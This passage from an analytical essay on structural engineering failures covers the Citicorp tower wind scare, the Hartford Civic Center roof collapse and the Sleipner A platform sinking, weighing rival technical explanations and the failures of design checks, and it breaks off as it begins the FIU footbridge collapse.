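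The engineers also prepared for a storm arriving before the repairs were finished. LeMessurier's office arranged emergency generators to power the damper, and Citicorp hired the damper's manufacturer to look after it. Robertson refused to count on it, because nobody had shown that it worked as a safety device. He had instruments fitted to the frame, hired weather forecasters and insisted on a plan to evacuate the building and the streets around it. The Red Cross was ready to mobilise up to 2,000 workers. City officials heard the full story on 8 August and raised no objection.

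The public heard much less. In a press release that day, Citicorp described extra welding and said the engineers had given assurances that there was no danger. A strike closed the city's main newspapers the next day, while a New York Times reporter was trying to reach LeMessurier. Carpenters and welders worked through the nights, and LeMessurier kept recalculating which joint to fix next.

On 1 September, Hurricane Ella was off North Carolina and heading towards New York. The crews had already reinforced the most critical joints, and LeMessurier told the bank that with the damper working the tower could withstand a storm expected once in 200 years. Ella turned out to sea. The welders finished in October, and LeMessurier reckoned the tower could then survive a 700-year storm without the damper. Citicorp put the cost at $4.3 million, according to LeMessurier, while the manager of the building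 contractor remembered spending $8 million on the structural repairs alone. LeMessurier's insurers paid $2 million, and nobody sued.

### Kremer's objections

After Morgenstern's article appeared in 1995, engineering teachers began presenting LeMessurier as a model of professional honesty. Kremer accepted that the tower had been dangerous but disputed much of the rest of the account, including whether anyone had overlooked corner winds. Robert McNamara, who managed the project in LeMessurier's office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, told Kremer that LeMessurier had studied corner winds early on and concluded that they "did not govern the design". Stanley Goldstein, the partner in charge in New York, said that the unusual frame had made it seem obvious that a tower designed for face winds could withstand corner winds.

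McNamara also contradicted the story of the bolts, saying that he had discussed the change with LeMessurier, that the Cambridge office had approved it in principle, and that the New York office had then approved the details. Both men, like LeMessurier, had reputations to protect, and Kremer relied mainly on letters and emails they wrote more than 25 years later. In LeMessurier's version, the error was that nobody did the calculation, whereas in theirs, he made a judgement about corner winds when the design still called for welded joints, and nobody revisited it when bolts replaced the welds.

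Kremer did not think the building code excused the omission. Until late 1968 New York had required frames to resist wind "from any direction", and engineers had considered corner winds when designing other tall buildings there. He argued that a radically new frame called for more than the routine analysis.

His harshest criticism concerned secrecy. The press release relied on a partial truth from LeMessurier, that expected wind speeds had been revised slightly upward. The acting building commissioner told a newspaper that the welding guarded against winds of up to 150 miles an hour, although the highest speed recorded in Manhattan was 113. People living and working in the 156 blocks of the evacuation zone did not know about the plan. In April 1995, a few weeks before the New Yorker article, LeMessurier presented a paper to other engineers that discussed the tower at length but did not mention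 the crisis. For 17 years, the profession had no chance to learn from the mistake or to check whether the design was flawed.

### The wind reconsidered

The first published test of the danger itself came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Park and colleagues did not have the measurements from Western Ontario, so they used public data from a wind tunnel at Tokyo Polytechnic University. The model there was a plain square block five times as tall as it was wide, at a scale of 1 to 478. Sensors recorded the pressure at 500 points on its surface 1,000 times a second for 30 seconds.

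The team applied the readings from 400 of these points to a computer model of a tower with legs at the middle of its sides. They scaled the wind to an hourly average of 44.6 metres a second at the roof and calculated the forces in the structure at each of the 30,000 instants. In the 1970s engineers had to reduce such records to a few typical loads and decide which to combine. Calculating the forces at every instant removes the need to guess which peaks coincide.

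They first compared the overturning moment, the wind force multiplied by its height above the ground, which measures how strongly the wind tends to tip the tower. For some members, they also compared the load each had to carry with the load it could carry.

| Peak value | Face wind | Corner wind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overturning moment along the wind (giganewton-metres) | 5.35 | 4.31 | −19% |
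| Overturning moment across the wind (giganewton-metres) | 6.01 | 2.90 | −52% |
| Force in the north and south legs (meganewtons) | 91.8 | 73.4 | −20% |
| Force in the west and east legs (meganewtons) | 104 | about 74 | −29% |
| Demand on a brace in the lowest tier, as a share of its capacity | 0.72 | 0.53 | −27% |

The corner wind was less severe for the structure by every measure, largely because of the difference in the second row. Air flowing past a square block sheds swirls from alternate sides, which rock the block sideways, and this effect was strongest when the wind hit a face head-on. LeMessurier's comparison of wind pushing on one face with wind pushing on two left out this rocking.

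NIST's *Blown Away*, a blog post by Dat Duthinh, who co-wrote the study, concludes that a building safely designed for face winds would also have been safe in corner winds, whether its braces were bolted or welded, and that the strengthening would have been unnecessary. In a longer version for Engineers Ireland (2019), he wrote that Hartley's question should not have caused any alarm. He also thought it curious that LeMessurier had never tried to change the city's building code, since a code that ignored corner winds would be dangerous if they really were the greater threat to square towers.

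Unlike the real tower, the computer model had 49 storeys and no wedge-shaped top, and it stood in open country, without tall neighbours to disturb the wind. The researchers lacked a complete set of blueprints, so they chose steel sizes that met a modern code. They argued that leaving out the top would not affect the comparison between the two winds, which seems reasonable, but conceded that they could not tell what effect the neighbours would have.

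The choice of steel sizes matters more. Because the researchers sized the braces themselves, their results can show which wind puts more load on a brace, but not how strong the real brace was. They also calculated the braces and columns but not the bolted joints. Their load case combined the wind with the full weight of the building and its contents, which is the right test for crushing in a column. Bolts are in most danger when the wind is strong and the weight holding the joint together is small, so engineers check them with a separate load case that counts only part of the weight.

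This gap does not restore the case for the corner-wind theory. Subtracting the compression from the building's weight, which made a 40% rise in wind tension so alarming, magnifies a fall in tension too. If corner winds put 25% less tension into the braces than face winds do, the net pull in the worked example falls from 0.25 to zero. But Duthinh's conclusion assumes a building "safely designed" for face winds, and the missing safety factor puts that assumption in doubt.

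### Why LeMessurier may have overestimated the danger

Duthinh later obtained Western Ontario's 1975 wind-tunnel report and watched a recording of a lecture LeMessurier gave in 1995. In Duthinh (2020), *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, he wrote that he now understood the decision to make the repairs. The tests had included the buildings within 610 metres of the tower, and LeMessurier said in the lecture that face winds had produced the higher overturning moments. That partly answers the worry about neighbouring buildings.

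Duthinh proposed that the problem lay in how LeMessurier combined the laboratory's measurements. The laboratory reported separate moments for the building's two main directions, and in a north-west wind each was about as large as in a wind squarely on the north or west face. LeMessurier appears to have treated the corner wind as two full face winds blowing steadily at the same time, which would double the force in some braces and remove it from others. But in real gusts, the push in one direction usually peaks at a different time from the push in the other.

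A doubling is much more than the 40% increase that Morgenstern reported. Both figures could be right if the first calculation applied 0.71 of a full face wind in each direction, and the later one, using the laboratory's figures, applied a full face wind in each. In the worked example, a doubling would raise the net pull from 0.25 to 1.25, five times the original. If the 16-year estimate was based on a calculation like that, it greatly exaggerated the risk.

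This is a reconstruction, and Duthinh was surprised that Davenport might have overlooked the randomness of gusts. Davenport, whom LeMessurier had consulted, had devised methods for dealing with it. The forces that Davenport's group calculated for each member in July 1978 would show whether they made this mistake, but Duthinh worked from the 1975 report and the lecture.

One of his supporting arguments also proves less than he suggests. He cites the current American standard, under which designers apply wind loads in the two directions together, each at 75% of its separate value. In a brace that both loads stress equally, this produces 1.5 times the stress of a single full load, and that 50% increase is larger than LeMessurier's original 40%. The rule confirms that a full doubling is too much, but it also implies that checking this tower one direction at a time, as its designers did, was not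 enough.

The NIST figures support this. At the worst instant of the face wind, the moment across the wind was 6.01. Park and colleagues give a combined moment of 6.58, which implies that the moment along the wind was then about 2.7. Braces that respond to both moments would have carried more load than a calculation for either direction alone could predict. So the finding that face winds were worse than corner winds does not show whether the original bolts were strong enough for face winds.

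### Missed hazard or false alarm

A check can pass a flawed design, or it can raise a *false alarm* by reporting a serious flaw where there is none. The evidence suggests that the reviews of this tower made both kinds of error, though it is stronger for one than for the other.

The review of the bolts in the 1970s was inadequate, whichever version of events is true. The engineers reduced the strength of critical joints in a new kind of frame without a documented check of corner winds, and apparently without the safety factor that guards against a small net pull. An engineer at the time could have made both checks, and Hartley showed this for the corner-wind check. If the NIST result holds for the real tower, Weinstein was right to tell her that it was safe in corner winds, but he gave her no calculation to justify his confidence.

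The danger was probably overstated in 1978. Two independent sets of wind-tunnel data suggest that corner winds tipped the tower less than face winds did, and Duthinh plausibly explains how LeMessurier could have thought otherwise. The figure of 1 in 16 also depended on weather statistics, and Park and colleagues note that the tower's designers lacked even modestly reliable records of hurricane speeds and directions. Neither NIST study calculated whether the joints were still too weak, which depends on the number of bolts and the face-wind forces. According to Kremer, though, a 1995 letter from Robertson's office to a trade magazine implied that the problems were worse than LeMessurier had admitted. A moderate weakness that needed repair seems more likely than either a sound building or one that would probably have fallen within a few decades.

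Popular accounts still give the original odds. ASCE's *An inside look resolving the danger surrounding NYC's Citicorp tower* (2025), a review of Michael Greenburg's book *The Great Miscalculation*, says the building could have collapsed under winds "far from improbable", and puts the chance at 1 in 50 a year, or 1 in 16 if the damper stopped. A headline on the Greek news site in.gr (2026) presented the 1 in 16 as fact. The review in the construction trade magazine ENR, *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, is more critical of LeMessurier and of the divided responsibility that allowed the use of bolts, but also repeats the figure. Neither review mentions the NIST studies.

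The repair was still sensible given what LeMessurier knew. He had a calculation showing that the tower might fall, the leading expert on wind had told him the forces could be even higher, and the hurricane season had begun. If the calculation was wrong, the repair would waste a few million dollars, a small loss compared with a possible collapse in midtown Manhattan. But the secrecy kept other engineers from examining the calculation. The welding also removed the only physical test of the bolts, so no one can tell from the tower's survival after October 1978 whether they would have held.

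LeMessurier described the mistakes in a 30-page report called Project SERENE, which he never released. According to ENR, Greenburg found the main Project SERENE file among LeMessurier's papers at Harvard University. An engineer could use that file, the shop drawings and the measurements from Western Ontario to recalculate the joint at the thirtieth floor for winds from every direction, which may settle the question.

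## The Hartford Civic Center roof, 1978

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center, a Connecticut arena that had opened three years earlier, collapsed during a snowstorm at 4:19 am on 18 January 1978. The roof's engineers had repeatedly declared it sound. It fell 25 metres onto 10,000 empty seats, and nobody was injured. Gammell's *Almost a Tragedy* reports that 4,746 people had watched a college basketball game there about six hours before.

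### A light roof on four legs

The roof was a *space frame*, a deep lattice of steel bars that spans in two directions. It measured 91 by 110 metres and weighed about 1,400 tons. Two horizontal grids of bars, one 6.4 metres above the other, formed squares of about 9 metres, and sloping bars joined the grids. Engineers Ireland's *Computers and Engineering Failure* puts the number of steel members at 2,300. Four pylons about 14 metres in from the edges held up the roof, so no columns blocked the view. One of the designers had described it in a magazine as "a delicate roof that would appear to float", which Sports Illustrated's *And the Roof Came Tumbling Down* (1978) quoted after the collapse.

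According to Martin and Delatte's *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (2001), the structural engineers, Fraoli, Blum and Yesselman, proposed this design to save money. It differed from normal space frames in several ways, so the engineers checked its safety with one of the most advanced computer programs of the time. The program calculated the force in each bar, which let them give each bar little more steel than it needed. Howard Epstein, a University of Connecticut engineer who investigated the collapse for the mayor, noticed that neighbouring bars sometimes differed in thickness by only a sixteenth of an inch. He took this as a sign that the designer relied very heavily on the computer's output.

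Under load, a roof like this bends downwards between its supports. The bending squeezes most of the upper grid and stretches most of the lower one. Steel bars resist pulling well, but a long thin bar that is squeezed can fail well before the steel itself reaches its limit.

### Buckling and bracing

If you stand a plastic ruler on end and press down, it bows sideways and gives way under a force far too small to crush the plastic. This is *buckling*. If someone holds the middle of the ruler still, it takes about four times the force, because each half now has to bow separately. The mathematician Leonhard Euler worked out the formula in the 18th century:

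P = π²EI / L²

P is the force at which a straight bar with hinged ends buckles, and E is the material's stiffness. I measures how well the cross-section's shape resists bending. L is the length between the supports that stop the bar from moving sideways. Halving L makes P four times as large, because the formula divides by L². The strength of the steel does not appear in the formula, so stronger steel does not help a slender bar. Short, thick bars gain less from a support in the middle because they crush before they buckle.

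A *brace* is anything that holds a bar still at a point between its ends. It has to stop the bar from moving in every direction in which it could bow, and it has to be stiff, because a brace that gives way like a spring provides only part of the benefit.

The shape of the Hartford bars made them depend more on their braces. Each bar was a cross made of four L-shaped strips of steel, called *angles*, placed back to back. The cross was easy to connect, but much of its steel was near the centre, where it did little to resist bending. Martin and Delatte suggest that students compare it with a square tube made from the same four angles. With their sample angles, 127 millimetres wide and 8 millimetres thick, the tube is about three and a half times as stiff in bending, so it would carry about three and a half times the force before it buckled.

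### The report to the city

Hartford appointed a three-member panel, which hired the engineering firm Lev Zetlin Associates (LZA) to find the cause. LZA reported in June 1978 that the roof had begun to fail as soon as it was complete. The designers had assumed that braces supported the 9.14-metre bars of the upper grid at their midpoints, so that each bar could buckle only over half its length, 4.57 metres. The joints in the finished roof did not provide that support.

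Along the edges of the roof, two smaller bars met each upper bar at its middle. They lay in the same vertical plane as the upper bar, so they could stop it from bowing up or down but not sideways. The upper bar was therefore unbraced sideways over its full 9.14 metres. By Euler's formula, that alone cut its capacity to a quarter of what it would have been with sideways bracing at the middle.

In the interior, the smaller bars gave some sideways support, but they joined the structure below the upper bar, through plates that could flex. Robert Loomis, a consulting engineer who worked with LZA on the investigation, recalled that the offset was about 280 millimetres and that LZA had found effective free lengths of between 4.6 and about 7.6 metres. At 7.6 metres, a slender bar has only 36% of the capacity it would have at 4.57 metres.

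*Hartford Civic Center Arena Roof Collapse* (Martin, 1999) compares the force the original design allowed on each type of connection with the force the connection as built could safely take.

| Location in the upper grid | Allowable force, as designed | Allowable force, as built | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| East and west edges | 712 kN | 69 kN | 10% |
| North and south edges | 823 kN | 262 kN | 32% |
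| Most of the interior | 2,780 kN | 1,615 kN | 58% |
| A few interior bars | 2,513 kN | 2,513 kN | 100% |

The missing brace accounts for only part of the loss on the east and west edges. LZA also found that some short posts carrying the roof covering stood on the middle of the edge bars and bent them, although the designers had not allowed for any bending. Some bars were more slender than AISC's steel rules permitted, and the plates holding the four angles together were sometimes so far apart that an angle could buckle on its own.

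Accounts of the collapse usually quote LZA's figures for the overload on the upper bars: 852% on the east and west edges, 213% on the north and south edges, and 72% on the interior bars running east to west. The last two follow from the table, since 823 is 3.14 times 262 and 2,780 is 1.72 times 1,615. The first row gives 936% rather than 852%, so LZA must have used slightly different numbers there. The percentages therefore seem to measure how far the load the designers allowed on a bar exceeded what it could safely carry as built. They do not mean that some bars were carrying nine times their strength on the night of the collapse, since a bar would fail long before that.

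The roof should have been able to carry at least 6.7 kilonewtons per square metre, but the total load that night was only between 3.2 and 3.5. That included the snow and the steel frame, which weighed about 1.10 against an estimate of 0.86. According to LZA's reconstruction, the weakest upper bars buckled and passed their load to their neighbours, which buckled in turn. Two long folds formed across the roof. The lower bars, which the designers had expected to be in tension, were now under compression and buckled too.

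### Rival explanations

Loomis and his family firm, Loomis and Loomis, saw many twisted bars in the wreckage. They concluded that the collapse began when sloping bars near the north-west pylon twisted, whereas LZA thought it began when upper bars bowed sideways. A cross-shaped bar can fail by twisting around its own length while its centre line stays straight, which engineers call *torsional buckling*. It is uncommon, and designers often overlook it.

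In April 1979 Loomis told a conference of buckling specialists his theory that twisting caused the collapse, and the Structural Stability Research Council's *Proceedings 1979* (1979) records the discussion. He calculated that 70 to 90 bars had buckled under the roof's own weight, and that a snow load of 0.6 to 0.7 kilonewtons per square metre would then have brought the roof down. He estimated the actual snow load at about 0.6. Loomis, Loomis and colleagues (1980), in *Torsional Buckling Study of Hartford Coliseum*, called it highly probable that twisting was the primary cause.

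This close match does not rule out LZA's theory, which put the snow load at collapse at about 0.8. Loomis himself said that a 9.14-metre bar would twist at nearly the same force at which it would bow sideways, so one can hardly distinguish the two theories by calculating the collapse load. He relied on textbook formulas for the twisting and hoped somebody would test similar bars in a laboratory.

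Epstein and his colleague Erling Smith, who served on the mayor's academic task force, blamed the collapse on poorly braced upper bars, as LZA had. In their computer model, the bars buckled in the fifth and sixth bays from the east end, while in LZA's they buckled in the third. Loomis attributed the difference mainly to different judgements about how stiff the braces were.

Hannskarl Bandel, a consultant working for the architect's insurers, blamed a faulty weld between the scoreboard and the roof. None of the other investigators agreed, and his client stood to gain if the cause was bad workmanship rather than bad design. A broken scoreboard weld also would not explain why the frame had sagged too much since construction. The original engineers disputed LZA's findings as well. All the parties settled out of court six years after the collapse, so no judge ruled on which experts were right.

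The three studies that blamed buckling disagree about which bars failed first and whether they bowed or twisted, but they agree that the compressed bars were much weaker than the designers believed. Loomis told the conference that his analysis and others had found nearly the same forces in the bars as the original documents. The designers had calculated the forces about right but overestimated the bars' strength. Loomis believed that a roof properly designed for those forces would have held about 5.7 kilonewtons per square metre.

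LZA did criticise the computer model. It included only the upper and lower bars and the main sloping ones, with the weight of the roof applied only where they met. LZA argued that a model with the smaller bars and the loads at mid-length would have shown the designers the instability and the bending. This is compatible with what Loomis said, because leaving out small bars has little effect on the forces in the large ones. But it meant that the engineers had to judge for themselves whether the small bars worked as braces, and nothing in the computer's output could correct them if they were wrong. (At the Sleipner A platform, by contrast, the errors were inside the computer analysis.)

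### Warnings during construction

The contractors assembled the frame on the ground. Before it was lifted, the inspection agency told the engineers that some of the joints had sunk more than expected, but the engineers did nothing. Hydraulic jacks then lifted the frame onto its pylons. Before the roof deck went on, the measured sag was twice the computer prediction. According to Hoke, the engineers replied that the calculations contained simplifying assumptions and that a difference of this size was normal.

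They could have tested that answer with simple arithmetic. A frame's sag is roughly proportional to its weight, and this one weighed about 28% more than estimated, which would account for 28% more sag but not 100%. The simplifications should have made the model overestimate the sag, since adding the missing bars would have made it stiffer. Buckled bars explain the excess, because a bar that has bowed adds little stiffness.

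Other roofs of the period give some idea of what was normal. Epstein said that some space frames sagged about half as much as predicted. Edward Becker, whose company had just built a similar roof in Augusta, Georgia, reported that it had sagged less than its engineer expected.

The difference between the measured and predicted sag at Hartford is less certain than most accounts suggest. Epstein put the measured sag at one and a half times the prediction, not twice. Loomis gave the measured sag as 12 to 13 inches (about 300 to 330 millimetres), and Martin and Delatte give the predicted sag at the middle as 13 inches, which would mean there was no discrepancy. Perhaps the 13 inches was a prediction for the finished roof. The measurements were of the bare frame, which made up a little less than half of the finished weight, so the prediction for that stage would have been about 6 inches, half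 of what was measured. That would weaken one of Loomis's arguments, because he calculated a sag of 11.7 inches with 74 bars buckled and thought it matched the measurements, but his figure was for the roof's full weight.

The subcontractor fitting panels around the outside of the roof then found that his steel supports did not fit the frame, which the sag had distorted. The project manager told him to deal with it or be responsible for the delay, so he cut some of the supports and remade others.

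A photograph taken during construction shows that two of the upper bars had bowed. The architect had recommended hiring a structural engineer to oversee the work, but the construction manager refused, saying it would waste money and he would inspect the project himself. After the collapse, he argued that he had been responsible only for making sure the contractors followed the design. LZA called the lack of an experienced structural engineer on site a serious mistake and thought the bowed bars should have alarmed any inspector.

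Some of the builders may have been alarmed. A newspaper reported in May 1978 that ironworkers had vowed never to enter the finished building, and Epstein had heard similar rumours from several people. But these stories came out after the collapse, and Epstein wondered whether the workers had just never built anything so light and flexible.

The last warning came from a member of the public, who noticed the sag and thought the roof unsafe. Martin and Delatte date this to 1974, while Hoke places it within a year of the arena's opening. City officials passed the concern to the engineers, who again said that the roof was fine, and the city accepted this. As at the Hyatt, the people who had produced the design also judged the warnings. Unlike the Hyatt's engineers, the Hartford engineers had a measurement of the real structure that contradicted their calculations, but they trusted the computer's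 results instead.

### The peer review that the city did not require

The project had no independent check. Hartford's department of licenses and inspection usually required peer review for projects of this size but did not require it for the arena. Martin and Delatte give no reason for the exception, and the other accounts of the collapse don't include one. Martin and Delatte wrote that by 2001 Connecticut was one of the few states that required peer review of certain buildings.

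LZA thought a second opinion would probably have exposed the flaws, but a reviewer who only repeated the computer analysis would have found almost the same forces as the designers and might have approved the roof. To find the flaw, the reviewer had to check the joint drawings for something that would stop the middle of each bar in the upper grid from moving sideways, and the bars along the edges had nothing that would.

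## The Sleipner A platform, Norway, 1991

The concrete base of Sleipner A, a gas platform for the Norwegian North Sea, sank in a fjord near Stavanger on 23 August 1991, during a ballast test before the builders fitted the deck. The computer analysis of the Hartford roof had given roughly the right forces, but the analysis of Sleipner A put the force at the ends of certain concrete walls at little more than half its true value. The designers then left out steel that those walls needed.

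Statoil, Norway's state oil company, had ordered the platform. Norwegian Contractors (NC) designed and built the base, the twelfth of its type that NC had made. All 22 people on board escaped unhurt and nothing polluted the fjord, so Norway held no public inquiry. Statoil and NC investigated separately and reached the same main conclusion, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). The research institute SINTEF, which advised Statoil, wrote a series of technical reports that stayed confidential until 1997 because of a long dispute over who should pay.

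### How the base sank

The base was a cluster of 24 hollow concrete cells, four of which continued upwards as shafts to carry the deck, to a height of 110 metres. NC built most of it afloat, adding ballast to sink it deeper as it grew. To fit the deck, crews lower a base like this until it is almost under water, float the deck over it, and pump water out so that the base rises and lifts the deck. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000) explain in *Failure of an Offshore Platform* that the lowered base sits about 20 metres deeper than it does in service, which puts its walls under the highest water pressure they will ever have to withstand. A base that is too heavy will not float or will be unstable under tow, so designers work with low safety margins instead of thickening the walls.

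Where neighbouring cells met, their walls enclosed small triangular gaps called *tricells*, 32 in all. Each had an opening at the top, so it filled with seawater once the cells went under. The water pushed outwards on the tricell's walls against much lower pressure inside the cells. On the earlier Gullfaks platforms, NC had closed the tricells and fitted pipes to control the water inside. According to *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004), a study based on interviews and internal reports, the Sleipner designers judged the pipes unnecessary and left a hole half a metre wide in the top of each tricell.

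At 5:49 am, when the base was about 5 metres short of its planned depth, the crew heard a loud bang and then two smaller ones. Lindberg reports in *Sleipner A GBS*, a Norwegian Petroleum Museum history, that almost 1,000 tonnes of water poured into the drilling shaft, far more than the pumps could handle. The base sank about 18 minutes after the first bang. Its cells burst inwards on the way down, and seismic stations recorded the impact. Collins and colleagues put the cost of the base at $180 million and the total loss at about $700 million.

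### The force at the end of a wall

Each tricell wall behaved like a short beam held at both ends and loaded evenly along its length. The load produced *shear*, a force that tends to slide one slice of material past the next. The shear was zero in the middle of the wall and rose steadily to half the total load at each end.

The wall's maximum shear force is at its ends and is easy to calculate by hand. A *head* of 65 metres, the pressure under that depth of water, is about 650 kilonewtons per square metre. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise for engineers who use simulation software, simplifies the wall to a clear length of 5 metres. Each end then carries the pressure on 2.5 metres of wall, or about 1,600 kilonewtons per metre of the wall's height. This result does not depend on the thickness of the wall or the stiffness of the concrete.

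The designers relied on a computer method called *finite element analysis*. An engineer divides a model of the structure into small blocks, or *elements*, that connect at points called *nodes*, and enters the loads and the stiffness of the material. The program assumes that each element deforms in a simple pattern determined entirely by the movements of its nodes. It finds the node movements that balance the forces at every node, then uses them to calculate the *stress*, or force per unit area, inside each element.

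Real concrete doesn't deform in such simple patterns, so the stresses are approximate. Smaller elements usually reduce the error, but they need more computing time. NC modelled the whole base in a single analysis with 23,000 elements, which left only a few for each wall.

The simplest elements each give one shear value, in effect the average over the element, so a coarse mesh underestimates the maximum at the end of the wall. With two equal elements across the wall, each gives half the maximum. With four, the last element gives 75% of it, and with six, 83%. An engineer who knows that shear rises in a straight line can correct for this by extending the line to the end of the wall.

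**Badly shaped elements.** The correction works only if the value inside each element is right, and these elements give the right value only when they are rectangular. The walls of a tricell meet at sharp corners, so the designers skewed some elements to fit. NAFEMS repeated the calculation with a similarly distorted mesh and got a shear about 48% too low at the middle of the element and about 62% too low at the end of the wall.

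In the same kind of model, the node forces balance the load however coarse the mesh is. If the engineers had added up the node forces along the end of the wall instead of using the stresses, they would have found the correct shear.

Statoil found that the actual analysis gave only 53% of the correct shear in the region that failed, a shortfall of 47% (*Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss*, Oil & Gas Journal, 1991). Wackers puts the shortfall at 43% and NAFEMS at about 45%. On the simplified wall above, an error of the size Statoil found would have given a shear of about 860 kilonewtons per metre instead of 1,600.

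### Where the steel stopped

Concrete cracks easily when stretched, and shear opens slanting cracks through a wall's thickness. *Stirrups*, thin steel bars that run through the wall, hold the two sides of such a crack together. In the bottom third of the tricell walls, the designers placed 12-millimetre stirrups every 170 millimetres in both directions. Near mid-height they doubled the vertical spacing, and higher up they used none. The wall between one tricell and the drilling shaft broke just above the highest stirrups, about 32 metres from the bottom of the base.

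Collins and colleagues give two reasons for the missing stirrups. The computer analysis underestimated the shear, and the 1977 Norwegian concrete code allowed far too much extra shear strength for a wall under compression along its length.

| | Head of water on the wall |
|---|---|
| Highest head the wall had to resist safely | 70 m |
| Required strength, with a safety factor of 1.5 | 105 m |
| Strength predicted by the code's rules | 120 m |
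| Head at which the wall failed (estimate) | about 65 m |
| Strength predicted by a later computer analysis | 62 m |

It is hard to tell how much each error contributed. If the 120-metre prediction used the correct forces, a checker who found the shear by hand and then applied the code would still have passed the wall. If it used the faulty forces, the correct shear would have cut the prediction to about 64 metres (53% of 120), and the checker would have seen the danger. Collins and colleagues attribute the figure to the code's rules, which favours the first reading. Statoil's investigators also concluded that correct forces alone would not have produced a correct design, because the corner joint needed its own detailed analysis and never got one.

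The steel at the corners was also badly arranged. Cracks had appeared in the tricell corners of NC's Statfjord A platform in the 1970s, and NC had since put bars shaped like bicycle handlebars across them. For Sleipner A, NC asked to use straight bars with a plate on each end, which were easier to place and left over from an earlier job. Dr. techn. Olav Olsen, the engineering firm that turned the forces into reinforcement, checked the straight bars and accepted them. The bars were about a metre long, and the crack ran around their ends.

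After the sinking, Olsen's firm hired Collins and Vecchio, professors at the University of Toronto, to study the failure. Their program used a model of cracked concrete they had developed from laboratory tests. Its first run predicted failure at a head of 62 metres, about 5% below the estimated 65. The Toronto team needed the program to predict when the shear force would break the wall. A hand calculation, which people sometimes credit with this match, gives only the force.

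The team ran 14 analyses and found that the wall could have resisted about 20 metres more head if the stirrups had continued upwards, or if the straight bars had been about half a metre longer. Either change would have raised the wall's capacity above the 70 metres it needed to survive, but not to the 105 metres that the safety factor required.

### Why the quality checks passed it

Sleipner A went through more formal checking than any of the American structures. NC wrote a quality assurance manual to national standards, and Statoil audited it. NC held internal engineering meetings and design reviews, and Norwegian regulations required an independent engineering firm to take part.

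That firm was Veritec, which had run the computer analysis for earlier platforms. For Sleipner A, NC did the analysis itself for the first time. It used different software and estimated about half the working hours that an outside firm had quoted. Veritec became a reviewer, but only of the documents that Statoil selected. Oil prices had fallen sharply in 1986, and Statoil wanted to spend fewer of its own hours on design reviews.

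Veritec nevertheless noticed part of the problem, and its reports expressed concern that irregular elements could make the results inaccurate. NC asked two consultants to check every skewed element in the model, and they proposed corrections to several, including some in the roofs of the cells. The skewed elements in the tricells stayed in the model. Their angles were 13 and 26 degrees away from square, within the 45 degrees accepted by the handbook that NC's engineers used, and similar elements had passed review on the Gullfaks C platform. The consultants were judging the elements' shape by a general rule. If they had compared the shear the computer calculated with half the pressure on the wall, they would have discovered how much the shape mattered there.

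The engineers made some manual checks, but at locations the software had flagged as critical, so the checks depended on the analysis they were supposed to test. The software evaluated several thousand locations under several hundred combinations of load. It did not flag the ends of the tricell walls because it had underestimated the shear there and overestimated the strength.

Later reviewers had little chance of spotting the missing stirrups on paper. The printed analysis report showed only selected results, and the rest went to Olsen's firm as computer data. To save money, the firm drew each tricell once, with every bar it might contain, and listed separately how many of each bar to place at each level, so the missing stirrups appeared as a zero in a list. Two of the firm's engineers told Wackers that someone had proposed putting a minimum amount of steel at every level, whatever the computer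 calculated. The team rejected this because steel added cost and weight, the thin walls had little room for it, and they trusted the results. Weight had become critical after Statoil announced that the deck would be heavier than planned.

Statoil blamed the internal controls at NC and its subcontractor, and said the analysis had received too few independent evaluations. SINTEF's report on quality assurance, which Wackers quotes, concluded that the design reviews had "obviously not functioned as intended".

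Wackers disagrees with this account of the failure. He accepts the technical findings but argues that there was "no error" in the design work as people experienced it, because the team broke no fixed rule and improved the design by the standards of their trade. In his view, the mistakes became visible only after the sinking. Some of his evidence comes from the designers, including a report they wrote in their own defence during the liability case. His argument is persuasive about the skewed elements, which no rule prohibited. He also shows how a sensible change could do harm. The designers filled in the tricell corners with extra concrete to shorten the walls. Their colleagues thought this clever, but it also cut the number of elements along each wall from six to four.

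It is less persuasive about the wall as a whole. NC already knew from Statfjord A that the tricell corners were vulnerable, so a reviewer did not need hindsight to pick them out. Calculating the shear at the end of the wall takes one multiplication, and engineers had used such calculations on the first platforms of this type. The error in the forces fits well with *understandable* in the sense used for the other cases. The code's overestimate of strength fits less well, since a careful engineer of the time could reasonably have trusted the code.

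### The test and the replacement

The submersion test was the only check on the finished design that did not depend on the designers' calculations. It left a hole in the drilling shaft, which nobody could explain away as the Hartford engineers had explained away measurements that contradicted their model. The test also put more pressure on the wall than it would have faced in service. The wall broke under a head of 65 metres, but the head in service would have been roughly 50 metres, so the wall might have stood for years with far less margin than anyone believed. Without the test, it would probably have failed during deck installation, with more people and equipment at risk. But the test was also a stage of construction on the only base NC had, and it came too late for the designers to correct the flaw.

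A test on a copy of one wall would have cost much less. After the sinking, investigators loaded full-scale copies of parts of the tricells at a laboratory in Borås, Sweden, and the results confirmed SINTEF's recalculations. For the replacement base, engineers also ran full-scale tests before each new stage of loading.

Statoil had promised to deliver gas from October 1993, and Collins and colleagues valued the lost production at perhaps $1 million a day. Finding and correcting every fault in the software would have taken too long, so the designers went back to the slide-rule methods of 20 years earlier. By the time new computer results were ready, they had designed the whole base by hand and the builders had finished most of it. Wackers describes a smaller change, in which the new base broadly followed the old design and the designers checked the computer results by hand. In both accounts,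 people calculated the forces without the program. The designers also made the walls thicker, improved the corners and used much more steel.

*Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997), a paper for a NAFEMS congress, recommended closer coordination between the preliminary design and the computer analysis, and more teaching of basic structural mechanics. Collins and colleagues wrote that engineers should always make simple hand calculations, however sophisticated the software, and should be generous with stirrups. Extra stirrups protect a wall even when the calculations are wrong.

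In late April 1993 the crew joined the new base to its deck in the same fjord. Gas production began on 24 August, two years and a day after the sinking.

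## The Florida International University footbridge, 2018

A separate firm had peer-reviewed and certified the design of the footbridge that collapsed near Miami on 15 March 2018, a safeguard that the Hyatt walkways and the Hartford roof lacked. Florida International University (FIU) wanted the bridge to link its campus with the city of Sweetwater, across an eight-lane road that carried 60,000 vehicles a day. The main span, which was 53 metres long and weighed about 860 tonnes, had been on its piers for five days when it fell onto cars waiting at a red light. One construction worker and five people in the cars died, and ten others were injured.

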